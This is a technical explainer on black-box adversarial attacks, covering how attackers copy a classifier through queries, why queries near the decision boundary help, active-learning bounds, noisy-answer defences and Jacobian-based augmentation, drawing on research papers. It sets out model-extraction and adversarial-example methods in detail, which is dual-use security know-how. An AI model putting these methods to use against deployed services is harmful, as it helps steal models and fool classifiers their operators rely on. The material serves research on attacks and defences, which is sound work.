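# Choosing queries near the decision boundary to improve a surrogate model in black-box adversarial attacks

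## Surrogate models, queries and decision boundaries

A black-box adversarial attack causes a machine-learning classifier to misclassify an input when the attacker can see only the classifier's answers. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier gets right, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and changes it so slightly that a person would still see a stop sign but the classifier assigns it to another class. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The standard ways of computing one require the classifier's gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the output, but attackers can't get these from a classifier behind an online service. Many attackers therefore send inputs to the classifier under attack, called the target model, record its answers, and train their own surrogate model (called a substitute in many papers) on the pairs. They can inspect the surrogate's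 gradients, so they compute adversarial examples on it and then try them on the target. An example that fools both models is said to transfer.

A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the answer it returns. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes prediction services that typically charge for each query and can monitor traffic for signs of copying, so an attacker has a limited query budget. Much of the research on surrogate models concerns how to use that budget, and a common recommendation is to send inputs near a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

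### A digit classifier under attack

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reported the first practical demonstration of such an attack, on a classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks automatically for its customers. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. After 36 hours the service had a model that read 94.97% of held-out digits correctly. The researchers could send it an image and get back a digit, but they never saw its architecture or weights.

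Acting as the attacker, the researchers drew each digit ten times on a laptop trackpad and had the target label the 100 images. They trained a small network on these labels, used its gradients to produce new images, had the target label those too, and repeated the process until the training set held 6,400 images. The final surrogate classified only 67.00% of the MNIST test images correctly. The researchers then altered all 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the surrogate's error. With a shift of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the target misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. A second surrogate, which started from 150 real MNIST images instead of hand-drawn ones, reached 81.20% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of its adversarial examples.

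The attacker in this example knows that the target accepts small grey images and returns one of ten digits, and may send it any image. The attacker does not know the network's design or the data it was trained on. The attacker cannot send every possible image, because with 256 grey levels per pixel there are $256^{784}$ of them. Papernot and colleagues tried sending random noise, but their surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

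MetaMind's interface returned hard labels, which name only the predicted class. Other services return soft labels, which give a probability for every class. For a handwritten digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9, the hard label might be "4", while the soft label might be 0.49 for 4, 0.47 for 9 and little for the rest, which tells the attacker that the two classes are nearly tied. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared the two label types got better surrogates from soft labels. Hard labels give the attacker less information per query, so the choice of queries matters more.

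### Where the boundary lies

A two-class classifier needs only one score $f(x)$, positive for one class and negative for the other, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where $f(x) = 0$. A classifier for the ten digits has ten scores, one for each digit. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the boundary of such a network as the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest score. Ties between lower scores don't affect the prediction, so an input where 3 and 8 tie but 5 scores highest is still classified as 5.

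How far is an input from the boundary? *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) takes the distance from $x$ to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ to be the length of the smallest displacement that produces a tie:

$$d_{ij}(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f_i(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta).$$

Researchers call the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary the margin of $x$. They also use "margin" for the difference between the two scores at $x$, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out this confusion. In a linear two-class model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the two quantities are proportional, since the distance is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. In a deep network, the slope varies across inputs, so an input with a small score gap may still be far from the boundary. Computing the gap takes one evaluation of the model,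 but computing the distance exactly is intractable for a deep network, so researchers approximate it, often by running an adversarial attack and measuring how far it moves the input to cross the boundary.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) infers from the existence of adversarial examples that ordinary images tend to lie close to the decision boundary. Yet deep networks withstand random noise rather well. These observations can both be true if the boundary is close in only a few of the many directions away from an image. An attacker who adds random noise to an image of a digit will usually stay on the same side of the boundary.

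### Accurate copies with misplaced boundaries

Write $f$ for the target's predicted class, $s$ for the surrogate's and $y$ for the true one. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, list the usual measures of a copy:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of test inputs with $s(x) = y$ |
| Agreement (also called fidelity) | share of test inputs with $s(x) = f(x)$, shared mistakes included |
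| Transfer rate | share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the target also misclassifies |

The accuracies of a target and its surrogate give only a range for how often the two models agree. If the target is right on 94.97% of a set of images and the surrogate on 81.20%, both are right on at least 76.17% and they differ on at least 13.77%, so they agree on between 76% and 86% of the images. Transfer rates also need careful interpretation, because a rate that counts every output that differs from the true label includes the target's own errors on unaltered images, about one in twenty for the MetaMind model.

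A surrogate can agree with the target on every test image and still misplace the boundary between those images. Suppose the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the target assigns class A below 0.3 and class B above it. Ordinary inputs occur only up to 0.2 and from 0.8 upwards. The surrogate, trained on labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8, puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.5. Its accuracy and agreement on ordinary inputs are perfect. If the attacker moves the B input at 0.8 to 0.49, just past the surrogate's boundary, the target still returns B and the attack fails. If the attacker moves the A input at 0.2 to 0.51, the attack succeeds, but it shifts the input by 0.31 when a little over 0.1 would have been enough.

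The second case suggests one reason bigger changes transfer better. Papernot and colleagues got a transfer rate of 22.35% with one of their surrogates when they shifted pixels by 0.25, and 85.22% when they shifted them by 0.5, which a person notices far more easily. If the surrogate's boundary is badly placed, the attacker must either accept more failures or make more visible changes.

Surrogates of real networks can also differ despite learning from the same labels. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) had a target label a set of Fashion-MNIST images, which are small grey pictures of clothes. They then repeatedly trained surrogates on those labels, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images. The surrogates agreed on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made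 of uniformly random pixels. The labels had therefore left a good deal of the boundary undecided, mostly away from ordinary images.

A surrogate that has never learned from the target can do much worse. Some transfer attacks use a ready-made model and, like those in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), send the target no queries while crafting adversarial examples. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many such attacks under the same conditions. A simple iterated form of the fast gradient sign method, run on the convolutional network ResNet-50, fooled that network on 99.6% of images. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and the vision transformer ViT, which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. Training the surrogate on the target's answers is a way to close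 that gap, but *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks in general have no guarantee of success.

### Copying for use and copying for attack

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two reasons for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants an accurate model without paying to develop it, and gains nothing by reproducing the target's errors. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the copy to help prepare something else, here adversarial examples, and needs its decision boundary to match the target's around the images to be altered. The surrogate built up from hand-drawn digits misclassified a third of the test set and would have been useless to a thief.

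Evidence is mixed on whether more accurate surrogates produce adversarial examples that transfer better. Papernot and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong correlation" between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate, based on three surrogates of a traffic-sign classifier. The least accurate (60.12%) transferred about as well as the other two (71.42%), or better. In their digit experiments, however, more accurate surrogates tended to transfer better. Across nine surrogate architectures, accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81% and transfer rates from 43.48% to 75.74%. The correlation calculated from these results is about 0.88, or about 0.81 without the one surrogate that shared the target's architecture. Nine networks on one easy dataset are weak evidence, but they do not support the idea that accuracy is irrelevant to transfer.

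The question is hard to settle from later work because many papers on black-box adversarial attacks report transfer but not accuracy or agreement. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues excluded such papers from their comparison of model-stealing attacks for that reason.

### Attacks that train no surrogate

An attacker with hard labels can also skip the surrogate and search directly for an adversarial version of one particular image. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the best-known method for this, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise. Each step moves this image sideways in a random direction, at a constant distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the result only if the target still misclassifies it, so the image moves along the target's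 boundary and gradually gets closer to the original. If the target still misclassifies the image after about half of the sideways moves, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale and the step length is about right. The attack shortens its steps if the proportion is much lower.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, put the walk at around a million queries for one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Later attacks needed tens of thousands and then a few thousand, a large part of which they used to estimate which way the boundary faces. SurFree skips this estimate, tries many random directions instead, and works with a few hundred to a thousand queries. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *ADBA*, save queries when comparing two directions of change by testing both at the same strength. If the target misclassifies only one of the two images, that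 image's direction is better, and the attack need not find exactly where the boundary lies along either. One comparison takes four queries on average.

Each of these attacks produces one altered image and no model, so the next image takes as many queries again. Maho and colleagues repeat the objection that training a surrogate can take a great many queries before it yields a single adversarial example. Once trained, however, the surrogate can be used to craft examples without further queries. The surrogate trained from hand-drawn digits used 6,400 queries and then yielded about 7,900 images that fooled the target, which is less than one query per image. Using that many queries would have been inefficient for a single image, and digits are an easy case. Brendel and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to natural photographs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with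 Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still lists as drawbacks the computation that surrogates require for ImageNet-sized tasks and their need for training data that closely resemble the target's.

### Active learning and the common loop

Training a surrogate on chosen queries is a form of active learning, in which the learner decides which inputs get labels. *A Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2020) distinguishes settings by which inputs the learner can query. In query synthesis, the learner can construct any input. In pool-based selection, it ranks a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs and picks the best. In the stream setting, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to request a label for each.

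*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows that, for some kinds of classifier, learning from constructed inputs requires far fewer labels than any method of choosing inputs from a pool. But researchers have tended to consider synthesis impractical because the constructed inputs may be unnatural and hard to interpret. This is a serious drawback when a human does the labelling, whereas a target model returns a class for any image of the right size, meaningful or not. The failure with random noise shows, however, that these labels are not always useful.

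Whichever setting they choose, attackers who select their queries follow much the same loop:

1. Train the surrogate on all the answers received so far.
2. Propose candidate inputs, by constructing them or by drawing on a pool.
3. Choose some of the candidates by a rule.
4. Send these to the target and record the answers.
5. Add the new pairs to the training set and retrain.

The methods differ mostly in steps 2 and 3. Both steps usually rely on the current surrogate, which is inaccurate at first. The surrogate trained on hand-drawn digits classified 18.70% of test digits correctly when it produced its first batch of new images. Researchers also disagree about how much the choice of queries helps. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) observes that papers on copying models report successes with far fewer queries than the active-learning literature would suggest, and attributes most of the difference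 to the data the attackers already had.

### The target's boundary and the surrogate's

The target and the surrogate each have a decision boundary, and the two lie in different places until the surrogate is a very good copy. Papers that recommend queries "near the boundary" may mean either one. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber describe a common technique in which the attacker crafts adversarial examples on the surrogate and queries the target with them to correct the surrogate near its own boundary. The Boundary Attack follows the target's boundary. In ADBA, "decision boundary" means a single number, the strength at which a change in a given direction first alters the target's answer.

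An attacker can search for the surrogate's boundary without querying the target, but each step towards the target's boundary takes a query. On the line from 0 to 1, the surrogate's boundary is at 0.5 and the target's is at 0.3. The attacker can find the point 0.5 using the surrogate alone. When the target labels it B, retraining moves the surrogate's boundary to 0.35, halfway between the nearest points labelled A and B. The point 0.31 is just beside the target's boundary and well inside the region that the surrogate assigns to A. The answer B there would contradict the surrogate, but the attacker cannot know to ask about 0.31 without first using queries to find it.

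## Why a query near the boundary can teach more

An attacker who does not know that the target's boundary is at 0.3 can still find it quickly by bisection, also called binary search. Suppose the attacker knows only that the target returns A at 0 and B at 1, and that the class changes once in between. The attacker first queries the midpoint, 0.5. The target returns B, so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The next query, at 0.25, returns A, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.5. Queries at 0.375 and 0.3125 both return B. Each query halves the range, and after ten queries it is $2^{-10} = 1/1024$ wide, from about 0.2998 to 0.3008.

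An attacker who queries random points between 0 and 1 also ends up with a gap between the highest point labelled A and the lowest labelled B. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the expected width of this gap after $n$ random queries is $2/(n+2)$. This is wider than the average distance between neighbouring points, $1/(n+1)$, because the boundary is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Reducing the expected width to 1/1024 takes 2,046 random queries. For a gap of about a millionth, bisection needs ten more queries than it does for 1/1024, while random sampling needs about 2.1 million in total.

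Nearly all of those random queries are wasted. Once the gap is 1/1024 wide, only about one random query in 1,024 lands inside it, and the attacker could have predicted the answers to the rest. For example, if the point at 0.3008 is B, the point at 0.9 must also be B. As Wang and Dughmi note, a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely gaps takes ten bits, so no method can do it reliably with fewer than ten queries.

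An attacker who doesn't know where the target's boundary is can learn more, on average, from a query on the surrogate's boundary than from one that happens to be nearer the target's. The earlier attacker had labelled points at 0.2 and 0.8 and a surrogate with its boundary at 0.5. A query at 0.31 would happen to shrink the gap between them from 0.6 to 0.11. But as far as this attacker knows, the target's boundary could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, so the answer to that query is more likely to be A, which would leave a gap of 0.49. Averaged over the boundary's possible positions, a query at 0.31 leaves a gap of 0.42, and a query at 0.5 leaves 0.30. Bisection gets close to the target's boundary because the surrogate's boundary moves towards it with each answer.

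### Halfspaces and the version space

In more than one dimension, the simplest classifier is a halfspace, which divides the space with a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin, the classifier is $f_w(x) = \operatorname{sign}(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $w$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and learning the classifier means learning the direction of $w$. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ the share of inputs on which the surrogate may differ from the target. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard comparison. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ labels for randomly drawn inputs, while an active learner needs about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels if the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian.

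The digit images in the MetaMind attack have 784 numbers each. For inputs of that size and an error of 1%, the two formulas give about 78,000 and 5,200. The formulas omit constant factors, so these figures only show the scale of the difference. There is little room to improve on the second formula, because a two-class hard label supplies at most one bit, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) point out in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that describing a halfspace to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits.

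The usual explanation for the saving uses the version space, the set of all models in a given class that fit every answer received so far. On the line, the version space is the set of thresholds inside the gap. For halfspaces, each candidate $w$ is a point on the surface of a sphere. A query $x$ cuts the sphere along the plane $\langle w, x\rangle = 0$, and the answer shows which side the target's $w$ is on, so the attacker can discard every candidate on the other side. If the cut divides the remaining candidates equally, either answer eliminates half of them. If all the remaining candidates give $x$ the same label, the cut misses them and the query eliminates none.

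This is why an input on the surrogate's boundary is often a sensible query. If the surrogate's direction is $w$, the inputs on its boundary are exactly those with $\langle w, x\rangle = 0$, so their cuts pass through $w$. When $w$ is near the middle of the version space, such a cut removes close to half of it. But a surrogate can fit all the answers and still be near the edge of the version space, where a cut through $w$ may remove very little. The direction of the cut also matters, because a lengthwise cut through a long, thin version space halves its volume but leaves the two ends as far apart as before.

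Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* dealt with this second problem in 2005 by counting pairs of models instead of measuring volume. The learner lists every pair of surviving models that differ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, since it cannot stop while any such pair survives. A query "$\rho$-splits" the list if, whichever answer comes back, at least a fraction $\rho$ of the pairs lose one or both models. The learner then needs roughly between $1/\rho$ and $d/\rho$ labels. For a threshold on a line, $\rho$ is 1/2. For halfspaces through the origin with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, it is 1/8 in any number of dimensions. In the worst case $\rho$ is about $\varepsilon$, and choosing the queries saves no labels.

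### Good queries may be missing from a pool

All this assumes that the learner can make a query that cuts the version space well, but a learner restricted to a pool may not have one. Wang and Dughmi give the example of points arranged along a convex curve, such as a circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from all the others, so if the target assigns B to a single point, a learner that can query only the points themselves may have to query nearly all of them. A learner that can construct inputs does much better by querying away from the curve. If three corners of a square drawn around the points have the same label, every point in the triangle between them must have it too, because the boundary is straight. In Wang and Dughmi's proof for the plane, each round of at most seven queries determines the labels of at least a twelfth of the remaining points, so the number of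 queries grows only logarithmically with the number of points.

A pool can make up for this only if it is very large. For Gaussian inputs and halfspaces that need not pass through the origin, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that selecting from a pool can't do much better than labelling randomly chosen points unless the pool grows exponentially with a power of $d$. Random points in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so when one class is rare, finding one member of it helps little in finding the next until the learner has collected roughly $d$ of them. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, shows that for halfspaces through the origin, a pool learner can nearly match a learner that constructs its queries, provided that every direction or its opposite can occur among the inputs and that no hyperplane through the origin contains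 a positive share of them. Even so, Sharma's method needs a pool that grows exponentially with the dimension when the inputs are spread evenly. Photographs aren't Gaussian, so neither theorem applies to them directly, but an attacker with a few thousand images has no theoretical reason to expect the most useful queries to be among them.

### Copying a model as an active-learning problem

Chandrasekaran and colleagues connected this theory to attacks with a formal definition. The attacker knows the class $\mathcal{F}$ that the target $f^*$ belongs to, for instance all halfspaces in 64 dimensions, and an error function $\mathrm{Err}$ fixed in advance. The attacker sends the server up to $q$ inputs, chosen freely and one after another, and gets back $f^*(x)$ for each. The attacker then outputs a model $\hat f$. The method is an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack with complexity $q$ and confidence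 $\gamma$ if

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Err}(\hat f) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f^* \in \mathcal{F},$$

where the probability is over the attacker's own random choices.

A query-synthesis learner works under these same conditions. It is given the class of models, constructs its own inputs and receives only labels. The attacker can run the learner unchanged, passing its queries to the server and returning the answers. If the learner reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ after $q$ queries, the attack has complexity $q$ and confidence $1-\delta$. The argument doesn't apply to a pool-based learner, because the attacker would first have to obtain inputs from the right distribution. Any query-synthesis algorithm that needs fewer labels therefore also gives an attack that needs fewer queries on the same class of models.

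The researchers tried this with only hard labels, on halfspaces they had trained on public datasets. Their algorithm approximates the version space after each answer and constructs an input that shrinks it quickly. For the largest model, which had 64 dimensions and was trained on a dataset of digits, the attack took 900 queries to find a $w$ within 0.0001 of the target's. Those queries would have cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 each. The formula $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ gives about 850 bits for a direction of that precision, so the attack used close to the fewest queries possible. On a breast-cancer dataset, an older method by Lowd and Meek, which searches along lines, took more than twice as many queries as the new algorithm and still had a much larger error.

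Soft labels would have made the attack far easier and boundary queries pointless. If a server returns a linear model's exact score for each input, each answer gives an equation in the model's unknown weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that solves these equations after $d+1$ queries, or 65 for a model with 64 input features. The queried points can be anywhere, as long as they don't all lie on the same hyperplane (a flat surface).

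The attack measures error as the distance between the true and estimated directions $w$, which is different from how often the two models disagree on the inputs a service receives. Wang and Dughmi point out that a learner with no information about the input distribution can't guarantee a small share of errors, because all the inputs that matter might lie where it never queried. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' attacker has no such information, so they measure the error in $w$, and they warn that the two kinds of error often don't correspond directly. If inputs are equally common in every direction, a distance of 0.0001 means that the models disagree on about 3 inputs in 100,000. If most inputs lie very close to the boundary, the models could disagree far more often. The distance is still useful for crafting adversarial examples, because $w$ is the gradient of a linear model's score and gives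 the direction in which to push any input.

### When the target gives wrong answers

A server can try to frustrate an attacker by answering wrongly some of the time. Suppose it flips each two-class answer independently with a fixed probability $\rho$ below one half (no relation to Dasgupta's $\rho$). The attacker can send each query several times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that if a learner needs $q_0$ correct answers to succeed with probability $1-\delta$, then

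$$q = \frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\, q_0 \ln\frac{q_0}{\delta}$$

queries are enough to succeed with probability $1-2\delta$. The factor $(1-2\rho)^2$ is small when answers are nearly random. With $\rho = 0.4$, $q_0 = 900$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1.8 million queries.

In practice the attack needed far fewer queries. The researchers used an algorithm by Chen and colleagues that breaks the $d$-dimensional problem into $d-1$ smaller ones and tolerates flipped labels without a majority vote on every query. With 40% of answers flipped, it recovered the 64-dimensional halfspace to the same precision with 36,546 queries, costing $3.65. That is about 40 times as many as it needed without noise, but any method would have needed roughly 29,000, because an answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.03 of a bit. Random flipping makes the attack more expensive without preventing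 it, and makes the service nearly useless to honest customers. The majority vote works only if the server flips answers independently each time. If the server stored its first answer to each input and returned it every time, repeating a query would add no information.

Noise that depends on the input is a bigger problem for the attacker. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a server that answers each query with a new $w$, drawn from a distribution centred on an accurate model. Nearly all of these models agree on inputs far from the boundary, so honest customers notice little, but the answers are almost random close to it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this server gave wrong answers, on average, to close to half of the inputs their algorithm constructed. Both of their active learners construct inputs very near the boundary, and neither could recover the model.

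A much simpler method worked, in which the attacker draws inputs evenly from the surface of a sphere, multiplies each by its answer (+1 or −1) and adds up the results. The parts at right angles to the target's $w$ tend to cancel out, while the parts along $w$ add up because answers far from the boundary are usually right. The direction of the sum is an estimate of $w$. The number of queries needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. An error of about 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, which would cost a dollar, and an error of 0.001 took around 10 million, which would cost a thousand dollars. Boundary queries are thus efficient only if the target answers reliably at the boundary. When the server adds its noise there, the attacker can learn more from queries far from the boundary.

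### Finding the other class first

Bisection must start with two inputs that have different labels. If one class is rare, finding an example of it may take more queries than the rest of the search. In Dasgupta's lower bound, the inputs lie on a circle and the classifier divides them with a straight line. The target either labels the whole circle A or labels it A except for one slice, which contains a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. The $1/\varepsilon$ possible slices don't overlap, so each query can test only one of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner must query about 500 of the 1,000 slices to have an even chance of finding the right one. It can then find both ends of the slice by bisection with a couple of dozen more queries.

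An attacker who can query points off the circle avoids this problem, as with the corners of the square. But Wang and Dughmi show that constructed queries don't help with a similar problem on a line, where the target returns B only inside one short interval. There are no points off the line to query, and the A answers don't indicate where the interval might be.

For halfspaces under Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues separate the two costs. Let $p$ be the share of inputs in the smaller class. Their algorithm uses about

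$$\min\!\left(\frac{1}{p}, \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) + d\cdot\operatorname{polylog}\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

queries, where "polylog" stands for some power of the logarithm. The first term is the search for the smaller class, which the learner can abandon if the class is so rare that ignoring it costs less than $\varepsilon$. The second is the work of locating the boundary. If someone supplies a few random examples of the smaller class, the first term disappears. Without noise, the attacker could also shorten the search by querying points extremely far from the origin, where even a very lopsided halfspace assigns many inputs to its smaller class. But a small amount of noise can defeat this trick, and it isn't available for images, whose pixels have a fixed range.

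In many attacks the search is easy. The attackers in the MetaMind experiment drew ten examples of every digit, and someone who wants a stop sign misclassified can usually find photographs of other signs. The lower bound matters more for pockets of another class that the attacker doesn't know about, since a surrogate trained without any input from such a pocket will probably miss it.

Active learning can still be useful for these classifiers despite such bounds. *The true sample complexity of active learning* shows that it often needs exponentially fewer labels in the limit, even where lower bounds of order $1/\varepsilon$ exist. Dasgupta's example uses a smaller slice for each smaller value of $\varepsilon$. For any one target, the size of the slice is fixed, so the attacker has to search for it only once, and each later improvement in precision takes few queries.

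### When no surrogate fits the target

The theory so far assumes that some model in the attacker's class matches the target exactly. Often none does, for example when the attacker trains a small network to copy a large one. Let $\nu$ be the share of inputs on which the best available surrogate differs from the target, and suppose the attacker wants a surrogate whose error is at most $\nu + \varepsilon$. Simple halving can now fail because even the best surrogate contradicts some of the target's answers. An attacker who discards every model that contradicts an answer may discard the best one, and perhaps eventually all of them.

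A more cautious learner keeps every model whose error might still be close to the best and queries only inputs on which those models disagree. How much this saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks. Researchers measure this with the disagreement coefficient, which Sharma defines as

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr[\,x \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\,]}{r}.$$

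Here $h^*$ is the best model, $B(h^*, r)$ is the set of models that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of inputs, and $\mathrm{DIS}$ is the region where at least two models in that set disagree. For a threshold on a line, the models in the set have thresholds up to $r$ away from the best one on either side. They disagree over a stretch of length $2r$, so the coefficient is 2. The coefficient is much larger for short intervals. If the best model assigns A everywhere, the set includes every interval of length $r$, and together these cover the whole line. The region of disagreement therefore doesn't shrink as $r$ does, and the coefficient is $1/\varepsilon$.

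If some model fits perfectly, the region of disagreement halves after roughly every $\theta d$ labels, according to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011). In this setting $d$ is a measure of how flexible the class of models is (its VC dimension), which for halfspaces through the origin is the number of input dimensions. If no model fits, *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) gives the number of labels for learners of this kind as about

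$$\theta(\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)d,$$

and Chandrasekaran and colleagues give about $(\nu+\varepsilon)d/\varepsilon^2$ for random labels. The table works out both formulas for a coefficient of 2. Constant factors are missing, so only the trend in the last column means much.

| Best surrogate's error $\nu$ | Extra error allowed $\varepsilon$ | Random labels | Chosen labels | Saving |
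|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $100d$ | $9d$ | 11 times |
| 0 | 0.001 | $1{,}000d$ | $14d$ | 72 times |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | $1{,}100d$ | $209d$ | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | $101{,}000d$ | $20{,}014d$ | 5 times |

When the best surrogate fits perfectly, the saving in labels grows as the attacker demands more precision. When the best surrogate is wrong on a tenth of inputs, the saving stays at a factor of about five, and it would vanish if the disagreement coefficient were 10 instead of 2. No algorithm can restore the exponential saving in general, because every active learner needs about $\nu^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ labels on some input distributions. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) describes a method whose bound on labels never exceeds the usual one for supervised learning, so the attacker need not do worse than with labels for randomly chosen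 inputs.

### Curved boundaries in many dimensions

An attacker could avoid a poor fit by training a large neural network, which can fit almost any boundary, but this flexibility makes each answer less informative. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ boundary points in general position determine a flat boundary completely, so a query in one place constrains the boundary everywhere else. A curved boundary may change direction a short distance from the points the attacker has queried.

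Suppose an input consists of two numbers, and for each value of the first, the class changes at some value of the second. The boundary is then a curve. If it can bend freely, the attacker might divide the first number's range into ten columns and bisect in each. Ten queries per column, or 100 in total, locate the curve in every column to within 1/1024 of the second number's range. With three numbers there are 100 columns, and the attacker needs 1,000 queries. With the 784 numbers of a small digit image there are $10^{783}$ columns. Each bisection still takes only ten queries, but the attacker can't make enough of them to cover the boundary.

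Even much simpler boundaries can be hard to learn. Wang and Dughmi construct a class in which each boundary has only four straight pieces, forming a flat line with one triangular bump. The height of the flat part varies very slightly from one boundary to the next, so anyone who knew the target could identify it with two queries, one just above the flat part and one just below. An attacker who doesn't know the target must either try the possible positions of the bump one by one or bisect the height until only one boundary remains. With $k$ positions, both methods take about $k$ queries, and combining them doesn't do substantially better. So an attacker may not be able to find the few highly informative queries near a boundary, even when they exist.

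The MetaMind attack succeeded with 6,400 queries, so trained networks can't be as irregular as the worst case allows. Training tends to produce some boundaries rather than others, and the surrogate may classify the points between queries much as the target does. But no theorem used so far describes that process, and the surrogates that Jagielski and colleagues trained on identical labels still often disagreed on inputs far from ordinary images. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the first near-optimal guarantees on the number of labels for deep active learning, but they concern a classifier's accuracy, and an accurate surrogate can still have its boundary in the wrong place.

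For a halfspace, the attacker can calculate before sending a query which candidates it would eliminate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered the same analysis "very complicated" for deep networks and left it to future work.

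## Making queries from the surrogate's gradients

Attackers who train a deep network as their surrogate therefore choose queries by rules of thumb. They can compute the surrogate's gradients without using any queries, and these gradients show which small changes to an image alter the output most. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that an attacker needs more labelled examples in the directions where the output varies quickly. For the attack on MetaMind, they used this idea to make new images from old ones, a method they named Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

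### One step of the method

The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ of a surrogate $F$ is a table of slopes, with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the score for that class rises as that pixel gets brighter. In every round, the attacker goes through the images $x$ in the training set $S$. For each one, the attacker takes the row for the class $O(x)$ that the target assigned and keeps only the sign of each entry. The new training set is

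$$S' = \{x + \lambda \operatorname{sgn}(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x \in S\} \cup S.$$

The attacker makes one new image from each image by brightening or darkening nearly every pixel by $\lambda$. Papernot and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. After the target labels the new images, the attacker retrains the surrogate from scratch.

This change alters the score of the assigned class more than any other change that shifts no pixel by more than a small $\lambda$. But the step has a fixed length regardless of how far the image is from the surrogate's decision boundary, so the new image can fall well short of that boundary or far beyond it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the straight-line distance between the old and new images is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ for a digit image of 784 pixels.

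The direction of the step is also less clear than later descriptions suggest. With a positive $\lambda$, the formula raises the score of the class the target has already assigned, which usually moves the image further from the boundary. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) and *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) instead describe the step as the fast gradient sign method, which increases the surrogate's error and so moves the image towards another class.

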